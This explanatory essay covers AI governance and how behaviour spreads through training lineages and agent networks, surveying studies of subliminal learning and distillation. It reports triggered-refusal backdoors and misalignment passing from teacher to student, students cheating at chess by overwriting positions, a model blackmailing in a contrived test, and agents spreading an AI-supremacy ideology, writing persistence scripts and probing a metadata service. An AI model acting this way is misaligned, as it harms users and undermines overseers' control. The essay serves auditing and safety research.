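# Governance tools for behaviour that spreads through AI training lineages and agent networks

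## Why tests of single models can miss behaviour that spreads

AI developers often make new models from existing ones, by further training an existing model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), by training on text that another model wrote, or both. Companies also run models as agents that pass messages and files to one another. A behaviour that starts in one system can spread to others through either training or these exchanges, but safety testing mostly covers one system at a time. Researchers and policy writers have therefore begun to ask what regulators and auditors should examine besides the individual model.

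A *trait* is a measurable behavioural tendency of a model, such as refusing to answer certain questions or expressing doubt about the current date. A *base model* is the set of trained weights that further training starts from. *Fine-tuning* continues training those weights on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to give a cheaper model much of a large model's skill. A model's *lineage* is the graph of the models its weights or training data came from and the models developers have made from it. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps with tools, often with a memory that lasts between sessions.

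### Two routes, and how they join

During training, a model can take on a trait from the weights, data or reward signals used to make it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. Staff traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher when they contained creature words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also grew in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, and staff found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in model outputs and some of those outputs become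 new training examples. The post does not separate the effect of this reuse from that of the reward itself. Users and employees noticed the problem, which no failing evaluation had pointed to.

On the interaction route, one agent's message, file or stored memory changes what another agent does, while the models' weights stay the same. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted an ideology in one of six coding agents, along with an instruction to spread it. In some runs the ideology passed to the others by direct message, and they wrote it into memory files that would outlast the session. Harmful ideologies spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. Because the models never changed, a test of the same models outside the network would have shown nothing unusual.

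Behaviour that spreads between agents can also enter training lineages, because developers record what agents do and train on the recordings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists new training data as one reason to build agents. In *AgentWorld*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a proxy that sits between an agent and its model, stores the model's inputs and outputs, and sends the records to a training program. They used it to train a small model on software tasks, raising its success rate from 5% to between 13% and 16%. Their recordings cover agents working with tools, not agents talking to each other, but the proxy could store messages from other agents too, since these would also reach the model as text. In one conversation that Papadopoulos and colleagues logged, an agent told another that even if both were erased, their idea would remain in "the training data of the future".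 This was probably role-play, but such a pipeline could preserve an idea in that way.

### Four models and what a test of one of them shows

A small example makes the problem easier to handle.

| Model | Starting weights | Further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | its own | none (base model) |
| B | A | fine-tuning on data its developer chose |
| C | A | B's outputs |
| D | a different base model | B's outputs |

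Agents running on B and on D then exchange messages. If an auditor tests B thoroughly and nobody tests the rest, what can the auditor conclude about C and D?

A trait of B may be missing in C, even though C has the same starting weights and learned from B's outputs. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, built almost exactly this arrangement with Google's Gemma-4B. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on questions from GPQA, a hard science test, and another to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger. They then trained fresh copies on each teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The test knowledge carried over at least in part, with the student's score rising from 29% to 36%. The trigger behaviour did not carry over, since the teacher refused 100% of triggered requests and the student only 1.5%, the same rate as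 an untouched copy. But when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of the written answers alone, it refused 85.5% of triggered requests, though it had never seen an example of the trigger at work. So whether a finding on B holds for C depends on the trait and on the form in which B's outputs reached C. An auditor who has only B does not know whether the distillation happened or how C's developer ran it.

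A clean result on B can also mislead, because some traits appear only under certain conditions. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started from a model that they had fine-tuned to name the owl whenever someone asked it to choose an animal. They then ran chains of ten further models, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained only on number sequences from its predecessor. Researchers call the passing of a trait through such unrelated data subliminal learning. The last models in three chains still named the owl in 38 of 180 answers under the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With an empty system prompt they never named it, although their internal activations still showed a shift towards the owl-naming teachers on every test question. A score of zero under one system prompt therefore did not mean that the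 trait was gone. The researchers picked two of the three chains because they expected them to transmit well, so the rates describe favourable conditions. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a model that never shows the trait could still pass it to the next one, which is the possibility an auditor of B would most want to rule out.

D has different base weights, which may protect it. Vo and colleagues report that in the original experiments on subliminal learning, transfer required a teacher and student with the same base or closely matched behaviour. But Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that a different base is not a dependable barrier when the teacher writes ordinary prose. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B in opposite directions on dilemmas where an agent can either pursue its work goal despite a stated risk of harm to people or accept a disadvantage to avoid the harm. Both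 versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B chose the safe action in 51.5% of test dilemmas after training on the harm-avoiding version's answers, and in 28% after training on the harm-accepting version's answers. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, Granite showed little difference. The effect on D therefore has to be measured separately for each teacher.

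In the same experiment, neither the harm-accepting nor the harm-avoiding teacher differed significantly from the original model on two standard benchmarks of compliance with harmful requests. An auditor who gave B only those benchmarks would have found nothing to report, even though the students would still have shifted.

Tests of single models also miss the effect of messages between the agents on B and D. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had models classify short texts alone, and then again after seeing a peer's opposite answer and explanation. When asked to tell sarcastic statements from literal ones, Google's gemma-27b gave the same label in all ten repetitions for 99.95% of the texts. Yet its average susceptibility to peers was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift towards the peer's answer, so a tester who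 naturally took its consistency for firmness would have been wrong. OpenAI's gpt-20b gave inconsistent labels for 58% of the texts when alone, but had the lowest susceptibility, 0.28. The experiment tested only one exchange about a choice between two labels, which is very different from agents sharing tools and memory for weeks. But it shows that we can't reliably infer how a model will behave with other models from how it behaves alone.

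Auditors should also test C, D and the pair of agents where they can. To do so, they need to know that C and D exist and learned from B, and that link is often hard to see. Security researchers already have this problem with flaws in model files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) follows one flawed model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, into 24 fine-tuned derivatives and 82 hosted applications, and finds that warnings stay attached to the original while exposure spreads through reuse. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Ten models make 45 pairs, not counting larger groups or different system prompts.

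### De Mooy's case against regulating one entity at a time

Michelle De Mooy, an independent researcher, published *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* in Tech Policy Press in March 2026, soon after Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had drawn wide attention. She argues that the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and most similar schemes look at one system at a time, along with its training data, outputs and documented failures. They therefore miss behaviour that moves between systems or arises only when systems interact.

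She names three mechanisms. In *sequential influence*, behaviour spreads down a training lineage. Her example is the many open models that trained on GPT-4's outputs and picked up its phrasing and level of caution. B affects C and D in this way. In *emergent coordination*, a pattern arises from interaction without anyone programming it, as when agents in one experiment organised a Valentine's Day party. This could happen among the agents running on B and D. In *cultural transmission*, shared themes, self-descriptions and styles of refusal persist across the wider population of models as each generation trains on text from the last.

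Sequential influence and cultural transmission overlap a good deal, since both work through training on model outputs. They differ mainly in scale, with sequential influence following a line of descent and cultural transmission spanning a whole industry. De Mooy's evidence for cultural transmission is also weaker. It is largely that nearly all large models present the same "helpful assistant" manner and refuse in similar ways. Two companies that want to please the same users could arrive at the same tone separately, and nobody can tell whether this happened or the models learned from each other without knowing who trained on what. De Mooy also accepts that emergent coordination has not yet appeared on Moltbook. She does not go through the provisions of the AI Act or the NIST framework, so her claim that current frameworks have no mechanism for such behaviour still needs checking rule by rule.

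Her four proposals are more specific than the diagnosis:

- Training lineage transparency: developers would have to disclose which models' outputs they used in training or fine-tuning.
- Behavioural pattern documentation: they would describe a model's recurring conversational norms, reasoning styles and refusal patterns in its safety documents, so that others have a baseline from which to detect drift.
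- Ecosystem monitoring: regulators or consortia would watch for convergence across models, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk as well as the health of each bank.
- Diversity safeguards: developers would have to show variety in training sources, evaluators and alignment strategies, above all when they sell to governments.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way as bad behaviour. De Mooy imagines two cases. In one, a widely used model answers policy questions in a confident, technocratic tone that users rate highly. Other developers train towards the same tone, and contested political questions start to look like technical ones, although every model passes its own harm evaluation. In the other, a leading model admits uncertainty and explains what evidence would change its answer. Users reward this too, and it spreads by the same means. Tang and Yen's measurements also suggest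 that good behaviour can spread, since their harm-avoiding Qwen teacher raised harm avoidance in all three of its students. A rule that blocked all inheritance would block good habits along with bad ones, which is a reason to find out what is spreading first.

### What an overseer can observe

An overseer has four kinds of evidence to work with: records, model weights, behaviour under test, and traffic between agents.

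Records show where a model came from, including its starting weights, its teachers and the rewards that shaped it. OpenAI could explain its goblins because it held the reward scores, the training samples and the fine-tuning data. An outsider with access only to the finished models could have counted the goblins but not explained them. But records can be incomplete. D's developer might leave B out, or might never have known about B if B's outputs arrived in text scraped from the web.

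An auditor who has the weights relies less on the developer's claims. Comparing C with A may still reveal that C began as a copy of A. D did not start that way, so the auditor needs other evidence of its connection to B. Measurements inside a model can also detect a trait that doesn't show in its answers, as in the owl experiment. But Vo and colleagues built their measurement from the base model and from teachers they knew to have the trait, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such teacher.

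Behavioural tests require the least from the developer, since the auditor only needs to be able to send the model questions, but choosing those questions is difficult. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) recommends testing both teacher and student on ambiguous scenarios, because a student's training data may show no sign of the unsafe habits the student picks up.

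Traffic means the messages, files, memory entries and tool calls that pass between agents. It is the most direct evidence of what B's agents and D's agents do to each other, but the developers of the two models may not have it. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in an AI supply chain can generally see only the components it manages. They add that an auditor can avoid this problem by testing the finished application as a whole, but then cannot see how the outcome came about. In the example, B's developer holds B's training records and D's developer holds D's, while a customer of both may hold the log of what the two models' agents wrote to each other.

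## How a model takes on behaviour from the model that trained it

In the four-model example, C and D both learned from B's outputs, but only C started from the same weights as B. How much that difference matters depends on what B wrote. In most experiments, subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data unrelated to it, is strong only when the student shares the teacher's base model. But traits can pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose answers, and deleting the answers that openly display a trait often doesn't prevent this.

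### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported the effect in a July preprint, and the journal Nature published the paper in April 2026. Their main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning it or by telling it in the system prompt that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the prompt supplies 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
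3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining prompts and answers, without the system prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student many versions of a question such as "What's your favourite animal?" and count how often it names the owl.

Student models fine-tuned on number lists from GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control is needed because fine-tuning on thousands of number lists could change a model's answers even if the teacher had no favourite.

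The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and it extended beyond harmless preferences to misalignment. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher they had made misaligned, kept only its correct and harmless-looking reasoning, and trained a student on that. The student gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

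The filter may have missed something. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the hidden trait in the data and also read many examples themselves, but neither method worked reliably. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently reran the procedure in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They had each teacher write 30,000 answers, filtered them, and kept 10,000 so that every student trained on the same amount. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control numbers scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

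Changing the student model gave more telling evidence. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to GPT-4.1 nano students but not to students built on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had carried a meaning that any model could read, the Qwen students should have picked up the trait too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the weights).

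### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) contains a short version of the argument.

Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let f(θ) be the outputs of a model with weights θ on the training prompts. Giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by Δθ_T. If that change is small, the teacher's outputs change by roughly

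f(θ₀ + Δθ_T) − f(θ₀) ≈ JΔθ_T

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each output changes with each weight. The student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

L(θ) = ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δθ_T)‖²

At θ₀ the gradient of this loss is approximately −JᵀJΔθ_T. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with learning rate η the student's first step is

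Δθ_S ≈ ηJᵀJΔθ_T

The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

Δθ_T · Δθ_S ≈ η Δθ_TᵀJᵀJΔθ_T = η‖JΔθ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. The product is zero only if that change made no first-order difference to the outputs on these prompts. The argument doesn't depend on what the prompts contain, so number lists can work as well as anything else. If the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step on some objective, the student's step also improves that objective or leaves it unchanged, to first order.

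The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. J describes how the teacher's change alters its outputs, and Jᵀ describes how the student's weights respond. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) likewise notes that in one-step training the two models have identical Jacobians because they have identical weights. If the base models differed, the two Jacobians would differ too, and their product could move the student's weights in any direction. Much of the student's training would also go toward closing differences between the base models that are unrelated to the trait.

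The theorem's guarantee still allows some of a student's weights to move the opposite way from the teacher's. For example, a model might have two weights and output their sum. If the teacher's first weight rises by 2 and its second falls by 1, its output rises by 1. A student that matches this output raises both weights equally. Its step has a positive dot product with the teacher's step, (2, −1), as the theorem requires, but its second weight has risen while the teacher's fell. A trait that depended on the second weight alone would get weaker in the student. The theorem is therefore consistent with the tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, in which some Qwen students named elephants, dogs or tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals.

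The theorem also does not cover a long training run. After the first step the student has new weights and a new Jacobian, and Zhang and Chen point out that later steps need not keep pointing along the teacher's change. In their small networks, making the teacher's change larger at first helped the student and later hurt it. Most language-model training also uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, and this rescaling alone is enough to break the inequality.

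Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

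On 78% of training steps, the imitation gradient pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition. The overlap was tiny, with a mean cosine of 0.0075 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel). But when Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before. The first-step account therefore seems roughly right for the whole run in this network. To use this removal as a remedy, a developer would have to know the trait in advance.

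### When the effect is strong and when it fails

Shared weights don't guarantee that a trait will pass from teacher to student. In their reproduction, van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B, although teacher and student shared a base model in every case. In one of the largest changes, Qwen students trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The researchers don't know why the trait barely passed in Ministral.

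In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation of which traits pass from teacher to student. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and a student trained on numbers the teacher generated learns a similar shift. Such a direction is called a steering vector, because adding it to a model's activations can steer its behaviour. When they reset the student's activations along its learned direction, more than half of the trait behaviour disappeared. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not pass to students, and the vectors for these four animals could not steer the original model either. On this account, base models matter because each represents the same concept with a different direction.

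The way the student trains matters as much as the data. Developers often save money by leaving a model's weights fixed and training a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. The adapter leaves less room for change, but Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting a simple preference is one of the easiest ways for a constrained model to fit the teacher's data.

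An earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA adapters. That now looks wrong, because full fine-tuning also passed on the trait strongly once Feng and colleagues supplied 500,000 lists. But the LoRA paper also found that the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt used in testing differs from the one used in training. This fits the result from Vo and colleagues, whose owl-naming models stopped naming owls when given an empty prompt. Feng and colleagues add that many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories, so a test that relied on the direct question would have missed the trait in those models.

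A favourite animal is a poor stand-in for the traits that worry regulators, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested harder traits in *Beyond Owls*, always using a teacher and student with the same base model. They trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27% to 44% on letter counting, and a different adapter setting raised this to 60%. The matching control stayed at 27%.

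In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student trained on number lists that contained no names or French, and then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none of those with male names. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word as well as the words the teacher chose. This result agrees with the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, in which a triggered refusal passed to the student through probabilities but not through written answers alone.

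In the most worrying of these results, an agent plays chess against an opponent it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat and trained students on its number lists, again with its probabilities. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of control teachers. The researchers chose set-ups that made transfer stronger and present the results as proof that it can happen. They don't estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

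### Google DeepMind's hereditary traits

Developers rarely train models on number lists. More often they have an existing model answer a wide range of prompts, filter out bad answers, and train a new pretrained model on the rest. In June 2026 the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal research update on why this filtering works so poorly. It studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after this stage of training, which the team calls "hereditary traits":

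- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that it is really 2026 when summarising documents dated 2026.
- **Blackmail.** The model resorts to blackmail in an artificial scenario that gives it the opportunity. The team itself describes the test as "highly contrived".
- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when someone repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

To find where the traits came from, the team compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, an open model without them, swapping one ingredient at a time. It drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's training set and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them in several runs. The runs differed only in the answers, which came from Olmo's original data (written by two other models), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

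Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from the Olmo data. Among the named teachers, those with higher scores tended to have students with higher scores. Negative emotion, by contrast, dropped when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and then stayed at about the same level whichever model wrote the answers. Knowing only the teacher's identity would therefore have helped a regulator predict two of the three traits.

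The team then swapped teachers on small groups of prompts. For date confusion, it picked the 734 prompts where the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's to the rest was enough to produce the trait. Using Olmo's answers to the chosen prompts and Gemini's to the rest removed it. But dropping the chosen prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest changed almost nothing.

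This result makes more sense if the remaining Gemini answers also favour the trait, though less strongly, than if the trait is contained in particular examples. Dropping the date prompts leaves the student with no guidance about dates, and adjacent behaviour "leaks in", as the team puts it. Swapping in Olmo's answers gives the student examples of a model handling dates normally. The team doesn't yet know whether the leak comes from mild examples that a filter misses or from the student inferring a whole character that fits the rest of the data.

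Google DeepMind takes these results as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, so the condition that Cloud and colleagues identified doesn't hold. The students also showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, so they weren't simply copying them.

The argument from starting weights has become somewhat weaker since June, because later experiments found subliminal transfer between models that don't share them. For date confusion, though, the prompt experiments provide a better argument. A signal unrelated to the meaning of the text should be spread across all the answers, so the 7% that mention dates should not matter so much. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, so a random 7% of Gemini's answers would have produced only a little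 of it. The case is less clear for blackmail, because many different subsets of the answers could produce it. Blackmail rose even when the team used Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, which made up under 1% of the data.

The finished Olmo model almost never identified blackmail as an option, so its clean score may reflect limited ability more than good behaviour. This weakens the comparison with Olmo but not the comparison between teachers, where the student was always Gemini 3 Flash.

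### Transfer between model families

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) found no sign that an American model trained on a Chinese model's outputs takes on the Chinese model's political censorship. The censorship might have been expected to carry over, given how readily behaviour follows the teacher. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla work for CTGT, a vendor that offers models made in this way, so the company had an interest in the result, though it released its prompts, scoring rules and models.

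Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. To measure censorship, they paired each question on a subject sensitive in China with a similar question about somewhere else. For example, they matched the Great Leap Forward famine with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs of political questions, DeepSeek scored 45.45 points higher on the Chinese subject than on its match. The gap was 0.43 points for the original GPT-OSS model and −1.39 for the version trained on DeepSeek's reasoning.

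The pairing is a good design because it distinguishes a model that avoids one country's history from one that avoids grim subjects in general. But the training data covered only financial reasoning, where DeepSeek presumably had little reason to censor anything. The result is reassuring for a bank that wants a better financial model, though it is weak evidence about a student trained on DeepSeek's answers to questions about history or current affairs.

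The students also differed in that GPT-OSS-120B was already a finished assistant with its own way of answering political questions, while Google DeepMind's student was a pretrained model that still had to learn how an assistant behaves. The second kind is probably easier to influence, but neither experiment tested this directly.

For data with no visible connection to the trait, the most systematic comparison comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used small open models whose makers had varied the initial random weights and the order of the pretraining data, which let them change one shared property at a time. They trained each student on number lists from a teacher with a preference for a particular animal, and counted how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

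| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

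The first four rows are for Pythia models. Every condition produced more high-scoring students than chance would, so the effect doesn't require a shared base, though a shared base makes it much larger. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, which a commercial developer would probably notice.

The shared base mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher with the different base had more effect than a teacher made from the student's own base. This kind of transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those of animal words even when the text mentions no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from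 a small Pythia model to a larger one.

Behaviour passes between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through number lists. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting Qwen teacher shifted the behaviour of IBM's Granite through correct answers to science questions. The forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that a Gemma model passed favourable views of subjects such as the United Kingdom and Catholicism to Qwen and OLMo students through normal-looking text, even after heavy filtering.

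Readers of the post disagreed about whether this counts as subliminal learning. Some preferred the term "subtle generalization", because open-ended answers can contain faint associations that any model could learn. One reader gave the filtered datasets to Claude Opus 4.5, with the subjects' names removed from the accompanying explanation. The model identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Ronald Reagan. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work on a similar experiment that also traced the transfer to slight cues in meaning, which people and language models can often find by reading the data.

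If a trait spreads through the meaning of the training data, an auditor has some chance of finding it there, but using a different base model offers little protection. If it spreads through patterns specific to one base model, reading the data is almost useless, but the student models at serious risk are mostly those that share that base.

### What to record about C and D

C shares B's base model, so C's developer can't rule out that C inherited a trait from B just because the training data never touched on the subject. Letter counting and cheating at chess both passed between models under those conditions. An auditor who learns of a fault in B should test C itself for it, using several system prompts and both direct and indirect questions.

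For D the type of data matters more. If B supplied number lists or answers on a narrow technical subject, the evidence suggests that little else will usually come across. If B answered thousands of varied prompts in prose, D may well take on some of B's habits despite its different base, particularly if D was still a pretrained model at the time. An auditor can make these judgements only if someone has recorded the relevant facts:

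- **The teacher and its exact version.** Two of the three hereditary traits changed with the teacher. The teacher's own training data are worth keeping too. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences passed on different amounts, depending on where the preference appeared in the documents that had taught it to them.
- **The base weights of teacher and student.** The record should identify the checkpoint, because product names can mislead. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o pass traits to each other as if they were one model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash share a brand but not their starting weights.
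- **The prompts and the answers.** These show whether the student trained on finance questions or on role-play. They also make a repair possible, since a developer who still has them can ask a different teacher to answer a suspect group and retrain.
- **The filtering.** A statement that the developer "removed harmful content" isn't enough. The record should include the rule, the amount removed, and whether the developer replaced the removed answers or only deleted them. The removal rate can itself be a warning. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, the filter rejected between 39% and 84% of the output of three unsafe teachers, but at most 3 of 400 items from either control. A low rate doesn't clear a teacher, however, because with larger models the filter kept most of the data and the unsafe behaviour still passed.
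- **The training method.** This includes whether the student saw text or probabilities, whether it trained through an adapter, and how many different examples it used. The same 25,800 number lists produced almost no cat-lovers under one method and a large majority under another, so an auditor who inspects a dataset without these settings can't tell what a student would learn from it.

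## How behaviour passes between agents that interact

Agents running on B and D can influence one another only through what they read, so a full log of their messages and files would contain everything that passed between them. They can change one another's behaviour quickly. In one run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with ordinary coding tasks were writing whale-translation software within 30 turns, after a teammate messaged them about whales.

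### Channels, copying and adoption

Agents affect one another through four main channels. A direct message reaches one recipient, usually at its next turn. A shared file reaches every agent that opens it, until someone deletes it. Lasting memory is text that an agent rereads at the start of a new session, so it can steer an agent that has no other record of the conversation that produced the text. Evaluation records can pass one agent's preferences to another without any argument or request, if agents score each other's work and adjust to the scores.

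Text can spread through these channels without persuading any agent. Some systems automatically store incoming text and show it to any agent that searches the shared memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish attacks on such systems, where the software does the copying, from "mind viruses", where an agent takes up an idea and passes it on itself. An engineer can stop the attacks by changing what the software stores. With mind viruses, the software works as intended, and the outcome depends on the receiving model and its instructions. Some cases combine the two, as when one agent persuades another to run an installation script that overwrites the second agent's instructions.

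*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between the rare event in which an agent first goes wrong, contagion, and recovery. Contagion requires an agent to encounter the bad strategy and then continue it. The paper proposes that an agent might almost never invent a prohibited shortcut but readily follow one that is presented as another agent's established plan. If so, an auditor who tests agents in isolation measures only how often the shortcut starts, and could badly underestimate how often a group takes it.

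### Six coding agents and a planted ideology

In the coding experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, six agents shared a workspace and each ran for 30 turns. Five had coding tasks and a memory file. The sixth, whose instructions contained the ideology, could only send messages. Another model, Kimi K2.5, had rewritten those instructions over several generations, and the researchers had kept the versions that spread best. The results therefore apply to ideas selected for their ability to spread, and an idea that arose by accident would probably spread less well.

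A model scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning clear advocacy of the ideology, counted as adoption. The memory file is a sensible place to look because a later session would start from it. But the scores may slightly overstate adoption under ordinary conditions, because a notice shortly before the end told agents that their context was about to disappear and invited them to save what mattered.

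Whether an ideology spread depended heavily on the receiving model and, in some models, on whether the ideology was harmful. An ideology of AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Advocacy for AI welfare, which the researchers class as benign, spread much more widely, except among the DeepSeek agents, which failed to write it to memory, apparently because they lacked the skill.

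Adoption also depended on the network's layout. In the first layout, the planted agent could message everyone. In the second, it could message only one teammate, who could message the rest, and adoption was low because the idea usually failed to pass from that teammate to the others. Much of the spread in the first layout came directly from the planted agent, so it was more like one agent repeatedly persuading others than an epidemic.

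Agents sometimes acted on the ideas they adopted. In trials with the AI supremacy ideology, Gemini agents often wrote scripts to make the message persist on the shared machine. In 1 of 20 trials, they also sent a command to the server's metadata service. None of this caused damage outside the test.

### Longer chains and the effect of a warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a chain of conversations to test whether an idea could survive many steps. Two agents talk for ten turns each, and then the software erases the conversation. Any agent that has adopted the idea keeps only its saved files and meets a fresh agent. The software loads one of those files into the agent's instructions at every start, and the agent can edit that file.

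That file was the main weakness. In tests of messages that asked agents to take a specific action and pass the request on, 88% of adopters had saved the message there, and they converted the next agent 55% of the time. The other 12% had saved it in an ordinary file and did so 17% of the time. They failed mostly because they never tried to pass it on. An auditor could check for such a file without running a model.

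Ideas also changed as they spread. One payload began as an argument for American dominance and ended, several agents later, as a remark about the importance of Linux servers, but it kept spreading just as well. A monitor searching for the original ideology would have reported that the problem was fading. The payloads that kept their content did so mostly through instructions for each agent to copy the text word for word.

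A model's resistance to one kind of content didn't always carry over to another. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy content, was about as susceptible to the action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected them even when the researchers placed them in its own instructions, and warned the other agent instead. Agents spread less content when they had tasks, mainly because the tasks distracted them. They were also more suspicious when the set-up described the exchange as taking place on a social network.

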